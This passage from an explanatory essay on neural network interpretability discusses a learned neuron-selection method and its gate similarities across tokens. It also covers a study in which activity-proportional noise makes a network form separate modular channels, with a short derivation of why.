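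This did not make the models less efficient. For the same amount of computation, sgatlin was competitive with four other designs, including ordinary neuron layers and mixtures of experts, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Adding a ReLU to the neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 21.1. The computation needed to choose neurons grows only with the square root of the size of the pool, although the model still has to store the whole pool.

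To see whether the selections were meaningful, Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and compared the gates for different tokens. Gates were similar among names, among punctuation marks, and among forms of the verb "to be". The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, but those for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Schug also intervened on the selected neurons and found that they play a causal role in recalling facts.

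These results show that the model reuses similar sets of neurons for related words, but we can still interpret a set mainly by looking at the words that select it. Related words probably also have similar activations before they reach the gates, so their gates might be similar anyway. Even if we know that one linear map handles names, we don't know what it does with them.

Training can also encourage a network to form separate modules. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on one input through its own random curve. During training, they added noise to every hidden neuron, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the neuron's activity. The network mixed the four inputs when $\alpha$ was 0, which gave every neuron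 the same amount of noise, but developed four separate channels when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2, which made more active neurons noisier.

In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \lVert a_j \rVert^2\, |h_j|^\alpha$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $a_j$ holds neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If $\alpha$ is 0, only the weights matter. Suppose two neurons carry signals $s$ and $t$ separately, or carry $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-t)/\sqrt{2}$. To output $s$ and $t$, both arrangements need the same total squared weight, so the noise gives no reason to separate them. In a linear network the cost is also the same when $\alpha$ is 2, because the squared activities add up to $s^2+t^2$ either way. This fits the finding that linear networks stayed mixed even with that kind of noise. Qian and colleagues conclude that the nonlinearity and the biases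 are probably essential.

The separate channels are easy to label by their inputs only because the researchers chose a task with four independent parts. A label such as "handles input 3" describes where the information goes, but the channel computes a random curve that has no name. The contextual task can't be divided this way because the correct output for an object depends on the context. Stronger noise separated the channels more clearly but increased the errors. The number of examples needed for modules to emerge grows exponentially with the number of parts in the task.
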